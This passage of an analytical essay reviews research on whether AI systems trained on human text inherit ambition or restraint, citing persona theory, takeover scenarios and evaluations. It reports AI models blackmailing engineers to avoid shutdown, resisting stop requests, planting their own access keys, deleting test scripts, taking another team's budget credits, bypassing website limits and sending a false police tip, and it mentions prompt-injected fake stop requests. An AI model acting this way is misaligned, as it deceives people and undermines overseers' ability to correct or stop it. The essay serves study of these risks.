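This doesn't refute the persona selection model. A chemistry professor would also be a poor guide to how the average person answers a chemistry question, and she is still human. The largest losses were in language and reasoning tasks, where developers train models to give the right answer and people often get it wrong. Binz and colleagues also show that post-training can have the opposite effect. Centaur, a model researchers trained further on people's answers, became better at predicting people, even in new experiments. But companies have little reason to sell an assistant that makes human mistakes.

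Reinforcement learning may also weaken the influence of personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that asking a model to play a particular character affects it less if its training rewarded answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. This kind of training may make the Assistant character more stable, which would preserve the model's likeness to humans. Or it may teach the network to solve problems in a way that depends little on any character, which would erode that likeness. The model's behavior would look much the same in either case.

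One participant in the discussion of Marks and colleagues' post expects the likeness to erode gradually, and quotes the scenario *AI 2027* to explain how. In the scenario, a company first succeeds in training an AI to be helpful, harmless and honest. It then trains the AI on long, difficult tasks, where strict honesty sometimes gets in the way. The AI's idea of honesty slowly loosens, until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Gathering resources and impressing people begin as ways to be a better assistant, but become goals in themselves. On this account, the Assistant itself changes until it resembles nobody in the training text, rather than a monster taking over from it.

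Marks and colleagues agree that much longer post-training could make AI less like a persona. They say they didn't notice this in 2025, when companies increased post-training substantially, but this is their impression, not a measurement. They think the risk would be greater if companies trained AI for work unlike anything people do, such as running factories in hundreds of places at once.

The training text now also includes a lot of writing by and about earlier AI assistants, and Marks and colleagues think new assistants already draw on it. A future assistant might therefore resemble earlier assistants more than it resembles people. So far this doesn't seem to have made networks worse at predicting humans, since Qwen improved at that while presumably being trained on more and more AI-written text. But a network can be very good at predicting humans and still produce an Assistant that is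 unlike them.

Superhuman ability raises a further problem, because no text records how a real superintelligence behaves. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true today but argues that it will fail for this reason. A network that becomes superintelligent will have to guess how a superintelligent Claude would act. It will face choices that nobody has concepts for yet, and it will have become superintelligent by solving huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems for rewards. Few people would choose to grow wiser that way, so there is no reason to expect the network to end up with the values that a wiser humanity would have.

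In the comments, one reader points out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another expects an AI's motives to survive, because it would never suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and have to invent a new personality. This reader worries more about an assistant that had always resented its work and stopped hiding it once it was powerful. The point about continuity is good, but it shows only that the AI's character wouldn't change overnight. In *AI 2027*, the character changes gradually and still ends up unrecognisable.

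### Copies, speed and childhood

Even an AI with a very human character would differ from humans in some ways. A company can run thousands of copies of an assistant, end any of them at any moment, and start each conversation without memories of the last. Marks and colleagues note that fiction contains few good role models for an AI in this position, which would need to be comfortable with being switched off and able to work with copies of itself. A network that relies on human examples instead may treat shutdown as death. In *AI 2027*, individual copies don't mind shutdown because it happens to them constantly, but the copies as a group protect themselves and try to gain influence, as human organisations do.

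Speed makes the same character more dangerous. A person who acts rashly for ten minutes can do only limited harm before somebody intervenes, but an equally rash AI might do a month's work in that time.

An AI without a body has no need for food or sleep, and knows about pain only from reading. It has also never been a child. Children are smaller and weaker than almost everyone around them, and learn what it is like to depend on someone else's goodwill. Marks and colleagues compare post-training to bringing up a child, but a child already wants its parents' approval.

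Emulating a brain would solve only part of this. An emulation of a modest village doctor would remember her body and her childhood. But she might be one of ten thousand copies, thinking a hundred times faster than her patients. Nobody knows how long she would stay modest under those conditions.

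## Whether human likeness makes domination more likely

How much human likeness adds to the danger depends on how dangerous a superintelligence would be without it. Suppose instrumental convergence is so strong that 95 percent of superintelligences would seize power if they could, whatever their final goals. Learning ambition from people could raise that share by at most 5 percentage points, while learning restraint could lower it by as much as 95. If convergence is so weak that only 5 percent would seize power, ambition could add up to 95 points and restraint could remove at most 5.

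So the people who most fear superintelligence have the most reason to hope that it turns out human-like. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any goal would lead it to take over, which leaves a decent human character as one of the few things that might stop it, though they don't expect training to produce one. LeCun thinks an AI will have no wish to dominate unless somebody builds it in. Training on human text might do that by accident, so on his own view he should worry about it more than they do. (He also expects language models to give way to a different kind of AI, which would partly solve the problem.)

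Human likeness could make an AI more or less likely to seize power. An AI tries to seize power if p > s + c, where p is its chance of success, s is the value it places on leaving things as they are, and c is its aversion to seizing power. Knowing how people think raises p, and a learned conscience raises c. Human likeness could also raise or lower s, since an AI might learn contentment from people or learn to resent being a servant.

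### Motives that aren't random

The theorems about power-seeking treat goals that favour one outcome as no more likely than goals that favour another. With random rewards and three rooms to choose from, the robot in the corridor avoids its off switch three times in four. We can't work out from the number of rooms whether a robot that learned its goals from human writing would avoid the switch more or less often than that. It might do so more often because most people in the text want to go on living, or less often if it had learned to act like a loyal servant and someone had asked it to switch itself off.

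Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training leaves open how an agent values situations it has never met. But a language model has read about coups, shutdowns and runaway machines before it can act, and it may draw on that reading in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid shutdown. Nearly all of these models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which they did not use software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

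Whether a language model would seek to dominate humans depends less on how many possible goals would make power useful than on which motives appear in the text it learns from and which of those motives training brings out.

### Learned ambition

Bengio and colleagues argue that training AI to imitate people is dangerous. A network can imitate any sort of person in its training text, and developers can't foresee every conversation, so they can't be sure which sort it will imitate. Many people in an AI's position would want more freedom and would lie to get it.

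People also deceive for smaller reasons. Someone with unpopular opinions may keep quiet to avoid trouble. Bengio and colleagues suspect that training an AI not to make objectionable remarks puts similar pressure on it, and the AI might learn to hide its inclinations instead of losing them.

Even so, they expect an AI to want to preserve itself mainly because survival is useful for other goals. Imitation would be a second source of this desire, and it could make an AI want to survive even when survival serves no other goal. LeCun pointed out that Russell's robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. A robot that had learned from novels to fear death would still have a reason to protect itself.

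There is some evidence that language models pick up human motives along with human words. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of tasks and had them choose one and do it. The models were much more likely to choose a task if the instructions promised $1,000 for completing it, even though nobody was going to pay them and they had nothing to spend the money on. But a more mundane explanation is that a large reward suggests the user cares about the task.

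#### Status

A wish for rank would lead to domination more directly. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a 1972 experiment on how people defer to one another. Two language models each rated how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then saw the other's rating and could change its own. Beforehand, Barkett told some models they were senior experts and others they were junior trainees. The table gives the share of about 500 trials in which each model moved towards its partner's rating.

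| Pair of models | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Identical copies, equal rank | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Stronger model senior, weaker model junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Stronger and weaker model, equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Stronger model junior, weaker model senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Barkett concludes that language models can form status hierarchies and warns that AI systems that sought status might deceive people or resist correction. But none of these models had a chance to seek status. They accepted the ranks they were given, and a trainee has good reason to listen to an expert even if neither cares about rank. Barkett also argues that differences in ability matter more than differences in rank, because the mixed pairs deferred so often. This may be a side effect of the design, since two copies of one model will often give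 the same first rating and so have no disagreement on which to defer.

The most worrying result is that the stronger model gave way about half as often when it believed it was senior as when it believed it was an equal. A superintelligence would know it was the expert without being told. If it had learned how senior people treat junior ones, it might give human opinions less weight simply by copying that behavior.

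### Stories about evil machines

Human text also contains many stories in which machines turn on their makers. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model might learn from such stories, and from warnings about AI risk, how an AI is supposed to behave. Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that one more story like theirs adds very little to those that already exist, and that companies can clean their training data if the problem proves real.

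Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary text. The second learned from text with almost everything about AI removed, along with hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The last two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

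The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of imagined situations. Each question offered a good action and a bad one that would help an AI pursue many different goals, for instance by keeping it running. In a question based on *AI 2027*, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in only one of the two sets of questions.

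| Pretraining text | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text was closer to guessing than to consistently choosing the bad option. The extra bad examples hardly changed this and had no effect in new situations, which fits the claim that one more story makes little difference. Removing the whole body of stories made a considerable difference, and adding good examples made a much larger one.

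The model in the second row of the table was trained on almost no text about AI but plenty about human ambition, yet it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. If human ambition were the main source of the bad choices, removing the text about AI should not have helped so much. The model may have treated the assistant as an ordinary helpful person because its training text described almost no other kind. This is only a guess, and a small model's answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of what a powerful AI would do.

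The benefit of the good examples survived post-training. When the researchers told the finished assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with ordinary pretraining still made bad choices 34 percent of the time, while the one trained on documents about good AI did so 9 percent of the time. The assistant trained on extra documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has clearly learned to recognise. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the finished assistant did worse.

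Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with a much more capable model. They trained it on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Blackmail in the tests fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They think the model had most likely learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because stories about admirable AI might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that misbehaved in other ways, by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

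### One vice brings others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, medicine or the future of humanity. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts. It also sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

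That last result suggests the model was learning what sort of character writes such code, as the persona selection model predicts. Someone who slips insecure code to a trusting customer probably has other faults, while a teacher who writes it for a class is harmless. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes research that found a "toxic persona" pattern inside the network. Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour.

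*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. The harmful behavior could then come from anything the safety training had suppressed, whereas a model that adopts a villain's character is drawing on what it learned about people. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, though, because the survey reports the same effect in models that never had safety training.

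The effect may also be stronger in more capable models. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that it was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in smaller ones. A more capable model has presumably learned more about which vices go together in people.

As Betley's model learned to cheat customers, it also began saying that AI should rule, though nobody had trained it to say so. That is the clearest evidence so far that learning from humans can produce a hostile attitude that no developer intended. But saying that AI should enslave humans is very different from trying to do it, and a character that says this openly is easy to notice.

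Misalignment would be worse if it were hidden. *Conditional misalignment* tested three common remedies: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed. All three could make the model pass the usual tests, but the broader misbehaviour came back when the researchers added cues that resembled the original training, such as a coding context. Tice and colleagues reported that pretraining on stories about good AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment either.

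Good behavior seems to generalize much as bad behavior does. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations like those in their tests, which reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the figure fell to about 3 percent. They got the same improvement from a far smaller set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Learning to advise people well apparently makes a model more inclined to behave well itself.

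### Learned restraint

Most people don't want to rule the world. They want a decent income, friends and some time to themselves, and an AI that learned such modest wants might have little use for more power. But it might learn the wants without being able to satisfy them. A contented person usually has a home and people who love them. An assistant that wanted the same things would have neither, and would spend all day helping people who did. It could then be less satisfied with its situation than an AI with no human wants at all.

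Morality is a more promising source of restraint, because it can stop even an AI that is unhappy with its position. But what a model learns by reading may not survive later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes and can either obey a charter of rules or choose the most profitable ship. They trained models on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

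The researchers then repeated the second stage but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the AI chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and less often when doing so cost more. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before. Another model, which they trained through rewards, sometimes quoted the charter in its private reasoning but still chose the profitable ship.

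This shows how a company that trained an AI to make money could weaken the AI's scruples without noticing. Human morality should be harder to dislodge than a made-up shipping charter, because far more of the training text supports it. But the pressure would also be greater if developers rewarded an AI for results over millions of tasks, sometimes including results it got by cutting corners.

#### Maternal instincts

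At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people even after it becomes far more powerful than they are. He argued that people won't be able to keep a superintelligence submissive, and that the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to give AI such instincts.

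Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton's framing of the problem at the same conference and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. LeCun was more sympathetic. He described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own proposal to build guardrails into AI, including empathy and submission to humans, much as evolution built instincts into animals.

Hinton's example is weaker than it sounds. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and she takes scissors away from it without asking. Because she loves the baby, she is very reluctant to hurt it and quite willing to overrule it. An AI with the same feelings would have a high c for harming people but perhaps a low one for taking control of them. Even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, the AI would probably be a benevolent keeper, the outcome Li objects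 to.

Maternal care is also conditional. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented many societies in which mothers abandoned newborns they lacked the means to raise. Mothers also usually care much more about their own children than about other people's, so developers would have to make an AI care about eight billion people the way a mother cares about her own children.

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about mothers, so it could easily learn to play a caring one. But a human mother's care rests partly on hormones and on drives that evolved long before writing, and a model can't acquire these from text that describes them. Marks and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether a learned character is enough without the underlying mechanism.

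### Refusing to take power

Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe without human-like motives if it refuses to do certain things, such as resist shutdown, copy itself to other computers without permission, or take over the world. It doesn't also have to want the right future. He calls motives human-like if they are built from human concepts, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motives if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

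His argument starts from the claim that an AI with perfect values of a certain kind would be as likely to dominate humans as one that only wants to make paperclips. Suppose an AI cares only about bringing about exactly the future that humanity would choose after long and careful thought. If it could easily take control, it probably would, since leaving quarrelsome and mistaken humans in charge would make that future less likely.

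An AI that refuses to seize power rules out certain kinds of action, even when the results would be good. Similarly, an honest person may refuse to tell a lie today even if that means they will tell five next week.

Carlsmith thinks such refusals can be a little alien and still work. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty" instead of honesty, a slightly different concept that happened to produce honest behaviour in training. Suppose schmonesty forbids all false statements except those that rhyme. The exception would be very strange, but it would hardly ever matter. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats in photographs. The software works differently from human sight, and carefully altered images that would fool no person can fool it, but it still does well on most new photographs.

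The comparison with cats works less well if the AI is looking for exceptions. Someone who photographs cats isn't usually trying to trick the software, but an AI that cared about schmonesty and badly wanted to make money would have a motive to discover that it could defraud people in verse. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If one route to a goal is forbidden, a clever agent finds the closest route that isn't. Human scruples have the same weakness, as tax avoidance shows. A rule against all unauthorised power would have fewer gaps than a rule against lying, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as unauthorised.

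Carlsmith worries more about prediction. We can often guess what a person will do in a new situation by imagining ourselves in it, and this might work for an AI that thought as people do. With an alien AI, we would have to rely on tests. But no safe test can exactly match the first time an AI could really take over, so developers would have to predict what it would do then. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to depend on superhuman AI with strange motives, though he thinks it might work.

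One reader, commenting on his essay, argues that human likeness matters for the refusals themselves. People keep to their principles partly because they want to think well of themselves, and feel good when they do. Companies mostly train AI to get results, so the reader expects its principles to be superficial and expects it to plan around them as it becomes more capable. The ships that Baines and colleagues' model chose give this some support. If the reader is right, an AI may need something like human pride or shame to keep refusing when the stakes are high.

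### Four possible superintelligences

Carlsmith's argument suggests that whether an AI would dominate humans depends more on whether it is determined to bring about long-term outcomes than on whether it resembles a person. We can test this by imagining four superintelligences.

| | Bent on long-term outcomes | Concerned with how it acts now |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | A reformer who wants to end war and poverty for good | A nurse who looks after today's patients and won't break certain rules |
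| Alien | A reward keeper that wants a number in its memory to stay as high as possible for ever | A translator that loves sentences with a certain rhythm and never resists shutdown |

The reward keeper comes from Bengio and colleagues, who compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and then grows large enough to take the fish from its trainer. An AI trained with rewards might likewise realise that each reward is only a number stored in a computer, and that it could set the number itself. To keep the number high permanently, it would have to make sure that nobody ever switched it off.

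Suppose that the reformer and the reward keeper both value the world as it is at 0.3, compared with 1 for a world they control. The reformer has a conscience, so its c is 0.2, and it tries to take over if its chance of success is above 50 percent. The reward keeper has no conscience and tries above 30 percent. The reformer's conscience therefore makes a difference only when the chance of success is between 30 and 50 percent. At 95 percent, both try. If either succeeded, people would lose control, though they would much rather live under the reformer, which would probably feed them and might even listen to them.

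The nurse and the translator are both much safer, because neither would gain much from controlling the world. The nurse is easier to predict. The translator might do something bizarre and even harmful, such as changing the dose in a medical leaflet because the new number sounded better. But wanting the sentence it is working on to have good rhythm gives it no reason to overthrow anyone.

Human likeness could still raise the risk by leading an AI to form long-term goals of its own. People rarely care only about today's work. They think about their children, join causes and want to be remembered, and a nurse who sees enough preventable deaths may decide to change the whole health system. An AI with a very human character might come to care about the distant future in the same way, without anyone giving it that goal. The AI translator is less likely to develop such concerns, unless its owners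 put it in charge of a ten-year project.

### A person with a superintelligence's power

People who hope that a human-like AI would be safe are assuming that a human with the same power would be safe. Economists study a very small version of this question with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger, who has no say. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments and found that the dictators gave away about 28 percent on average, and that more than a third gave nothing.

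Real dictators make humanity look worse, but they are not a fair sample, because most of them fought hard for the position. A company could choose a much better character for its AI, but a good character doesn't remove the temptation to take power. The compassion that helps make the nurse trustworthy with patients could also give her a reason to take over. If she could stop a war tonight by taking control of both armies, refusing would mean letting thousands of people die. If she agreed, there would be another war next month and a famine after that, and each time she would find it harder to explain why she should give the power back.

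She would also have lost most of what keeps ordinary people in check. Someone who starts to abuse power usually has colleagues who object and allies who may desert, and will eventually die. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote himself reminders not to let power change him, and by most accounts he ruled conscientiously, but his son and successor Commodus did not. A superintelligence that built its own successor would also risk passing power to one without its restraint, possibly within weeks.

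Carlsmith points out that the usual argument about flawed AI values also applies to people. If a superintelligence would ruin the world because its values were slightly wrong, your neighbour might do the same with that much power, since her values differ from yours and she is probably a bit selfish. He takes this partly as a reason to doubt the argument and partly as a reason to worry about people too. Both responses seem right. A randomly chosen person would probably be a less terrible ruler than a reward keeper, because almost everyone wants other people to exist. But few of us would agree to give a random person that much power, and we would most trust someone who would refuse it.

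## What present AI systems do when power is within reach

Researchers can give a present AI agent the chance to take a little power, such as another team's budget or permanent access to a server, and see whether it takes more than its job requires. They cannot yet observe whether a superintelligence would take over the world.

### Ten jobs on a server

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven AI models work as administrators of a Linux computer. One job was to make sure that people could log in only with a digital key. While doing this, a model could also add a key of its own so that it could get back in later. Extra power would have been useful in these jobs, but none of them required it. The researchers counted it as power-seeking if a model tried to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the job needed.

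Each run consisted of ten jobs in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per job. The model could see the names of all ten jobs from the start, and it received its test results as it worked. In half the runs, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests. In half of the runs with this warning and half of those without it, they also told the model that they would review its work for shortcuts. This gave four conditions, and each of the seven models did ten runs in each, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

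An AI judge flagged 51 of the jobs, or 1.82 percent, as power-seeking. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of these and decided that the other 11 were harmless. They also checked a sample of the jobs that the judge had passed and agreed with it every time, so Azarm and colleagues assumed that it was right about all 2,749. If it was, the models sought power in about 1.4 percent of jobs. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, the researchers estimated these rates:

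| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the total, but some of what it did looks more like error than an attempt to gain power. It would finish one job and start the next before anyone asked it to, guessing what the next job involved from its name. Azarm and colleagues say its score would have been lower if they had counted such mistakes separately.

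The threat of termination didn't make the models seek more power overall. The judge flagged 14 of 700 jobs when the models received neither message, 7 when they received only the threat, and 15 in each of the other two conditions. But the threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes went back to fix jobs it had failed when its pass rate fell just below 70 percent, and wrote openly that it was trying to get above the threshold. This is self-preservation, though an employee with a bad performance review might do the same.

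To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges, go beyond its assigned jobs and ignore signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can spot obvious cases. But an AI that wanted power for its own purposes might seek it less openly.

The researchers scored disobedience to security alerts separately, so the low rates also exclude it. They sometimes interrupted a model with an alert that told it to abandon its job and included the correct code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, arguing that they came from an impostor. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and asked for a signed message, which the system had no way to provide.

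### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud services were about to slow down because its budget had run short. The model could ask for more money or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

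Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the results for six of the versions, with 210 attempts at each.

| Version | Attempts in which the model took the shortcut |
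|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method blocked | 17.6% |

Models were much more likely to take a shortcut when they could not succeed without it, but telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the approved method failed in the budget task, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported that the money was still short and left the task unfinished.

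The 5.1 percent isn't comparable with the 1.4 percent in *SysAdmin* because it includes 18 cases in which the model had permission and many more in which the honest method couldn't work. Azarm and colleagues could notice forms of power-seeking that nobody had anticipated, but someone had to judge what each job needed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead looked for one shortcut per task, which software could check for. Because they changed one condition at a time, they could also see what made models take the shortcut.

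### Being told to stop

Researchers have studied resistance to shutdown, the example Russell and LeCun argued about, more than any other kind of power-seeking. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a well-known experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

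These figures are alarming, but they depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, though only to 72 percent in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and told them they could comply by asking for the next problem, and none resisted. Thorstad concludes that the experiment isn't strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He adds that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the results for models other than Grok 4 could count against widespread resistance.

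In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) let models check whether a request to stop really came from the person in charge, which removed another possible source of confusion. They inserted such requests into records of programming work and tested seven recent models 63,000 times. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded conversations with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese model, had the highest rate, at 11.7 percent on the second set.

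Models disobeyed requests to stop much more often when they couldn't check whether the requests were genuine. On the second set of tasks, the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 percent. But Fable 5 obeyed only 1 of 32 fake requests that the researchers hid in files it was reading, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. An agent that stops whenever any text tells it to isn't safe either, because anyone could switch it off. Cases in which a model confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop are more worrying. They made up 61 percent of the failures in the developers' conversations, or slightly under 1 percent of those tests.

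### Unintended actions on real websites

AI agents have also misbehaved outside simulations. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models acted improperly on real websites. They ran commands on someone else's server, submitted real forms, accessed data behind a fee or other restriction, and got around limits on their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

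Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the cases were much less serious than the security incidents it reported in July and September. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, places them at the milder end of a series of incidents disclosed by Anthropic and OpenAI that also includes the hacking of outside websites.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that couldn't finish its task as given worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Many of the tasks were unclear or impossible. Anthropic has cut off live internet access during its internal tests until it is confident that its safeguards catch such behaviour. It is also repairing or removing training exercises that encourage Claude to get around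 restrictions.

In a quite different case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote as a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description nearby, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police system treated the tip as spam.

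The report collects incidents and doesn't measure how often they happen. But it shows that the pattern in *Instrumental Choices*, where models took shortcuts mainly when the approved method failed, also occurs outside artificial office tasks.

### What the models were after

Carlsmith sorts known cases of AI behaviour such as deceiving people and resisting shutdown by what the AI seemed to be pursuing. The AI might have had a goal that people can easily recognise, often because it was in the instructions. It might have slipped into a different persona, just been trying to complete its task, or come to value power or survival for its own sake.

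Giving a model an explicit long-term goal can make it much more likely to scheme, which roughly means working covertly against the people in charge. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested four older models and found that they schemed in 74 to 81 percent of tests when given such a goal. Putting them under pressure as well added little. These rates are far higher than those in *SysAdmin*, where the models had only a list of chores. This is a concern because companies that want an AI to run a business for years will have to give it long-term goals.

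A change of persona seems the best explanation for the false police tip, since the model wrote what a witness might write and gained nothing by it. It also seems to explain emergent misalignment, and perhaps the blackmail in Anthropic's earlier tests, if the models were continuing a familiar kind of story about AI.

The most common explanation for these cases is that the model was trying to complete its task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues read the records of all 86 shortcuts and found that 83 were attempts to get the task done. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved method first. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged 1 percent of jobs that took five turns or fewer and 8.7 percent of those that took 16 to 20. GPT-5.2 struggled with one job for 15 turns and then deleted the script meant to test its work. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a hard job after four or five turns. It had the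 cleanest record of all the models, but it completed at most 43 percent of its jobs in any condition.

The same motive appears when models refuse to stop. When a message told the model Kimi K3 that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop immediately, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Other models said they were almost finished. These reasons are less sinister than a desire for power, but a system can resist being stopped without any such desire, as in Russell's example of the coffee robot.

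There is little sign so far that models value power for itself. If they did, they should sometimes take it when it doesn't help with the task. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took a useless shortcut only once in 210 attempts, even though they had permission. Biyani and colleagues also found that models were least likely to keep working when the message said someone had cancelled the task. We would expect this of a model that cares about the task and not about staying switched on, but it is weak evidence because the message didn't mention switching the model off.

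### Calculation or imitation

A model that takes a shortcut to finish its task might have worked out that the shortcut would help, or it might be copying what people or fictional AI characters do in similar situations. We can try to separate these explanations by changing how useful the shortcut is while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. A model that reasons about means and ends should be less likely to take the shortcut when it stops being useful, while a model that is acting out a story about a scheming AI should respond more to dramatic details.

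*Instrumental Choices* comes close to this test, and its results favour reasoning as the explanation. When the shortcut was permitted, models took it in 8.1 percent of attempts if it was useful and 0.5 percent if it wasn't. Describing success as critical had no effect on the rate, and adding language about existential stakes didn't increase it.

But people also take shortcuts mainly when they help, so a good imitator of people would do the same. To tell imitation from reasoning about a goal, we would need situations in which the two lead to opposite actions. Suppose an AI's only goal is to cure a disease, and it learns that a better model will take over the work if it shuts down. An AI that reasoned purely from its goal would shut down, while one that had absorbed the human wish to live might look for excuses to stay on. LeCun's point about the coffee robot suggests another test, which is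 whether the robot still resists being switched off after it has delivered the coffee. If it does, it must be resisting for some reason other than the delivery.

Showing that a model can reason about one task also doesn't show instrumental convergence, which concerns many different final goals. To test for convergence, researchers could give the same model several unrelated long-term goals and see whether it gathers the same resources each time. If it does, even when people with those goals usually don't, imitation is an unlikely explanation. Imitation and reasoning can also both explain the behavior, since a model may have learned to reason about means and ends from people doing so in its training text.

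### What low rates can show

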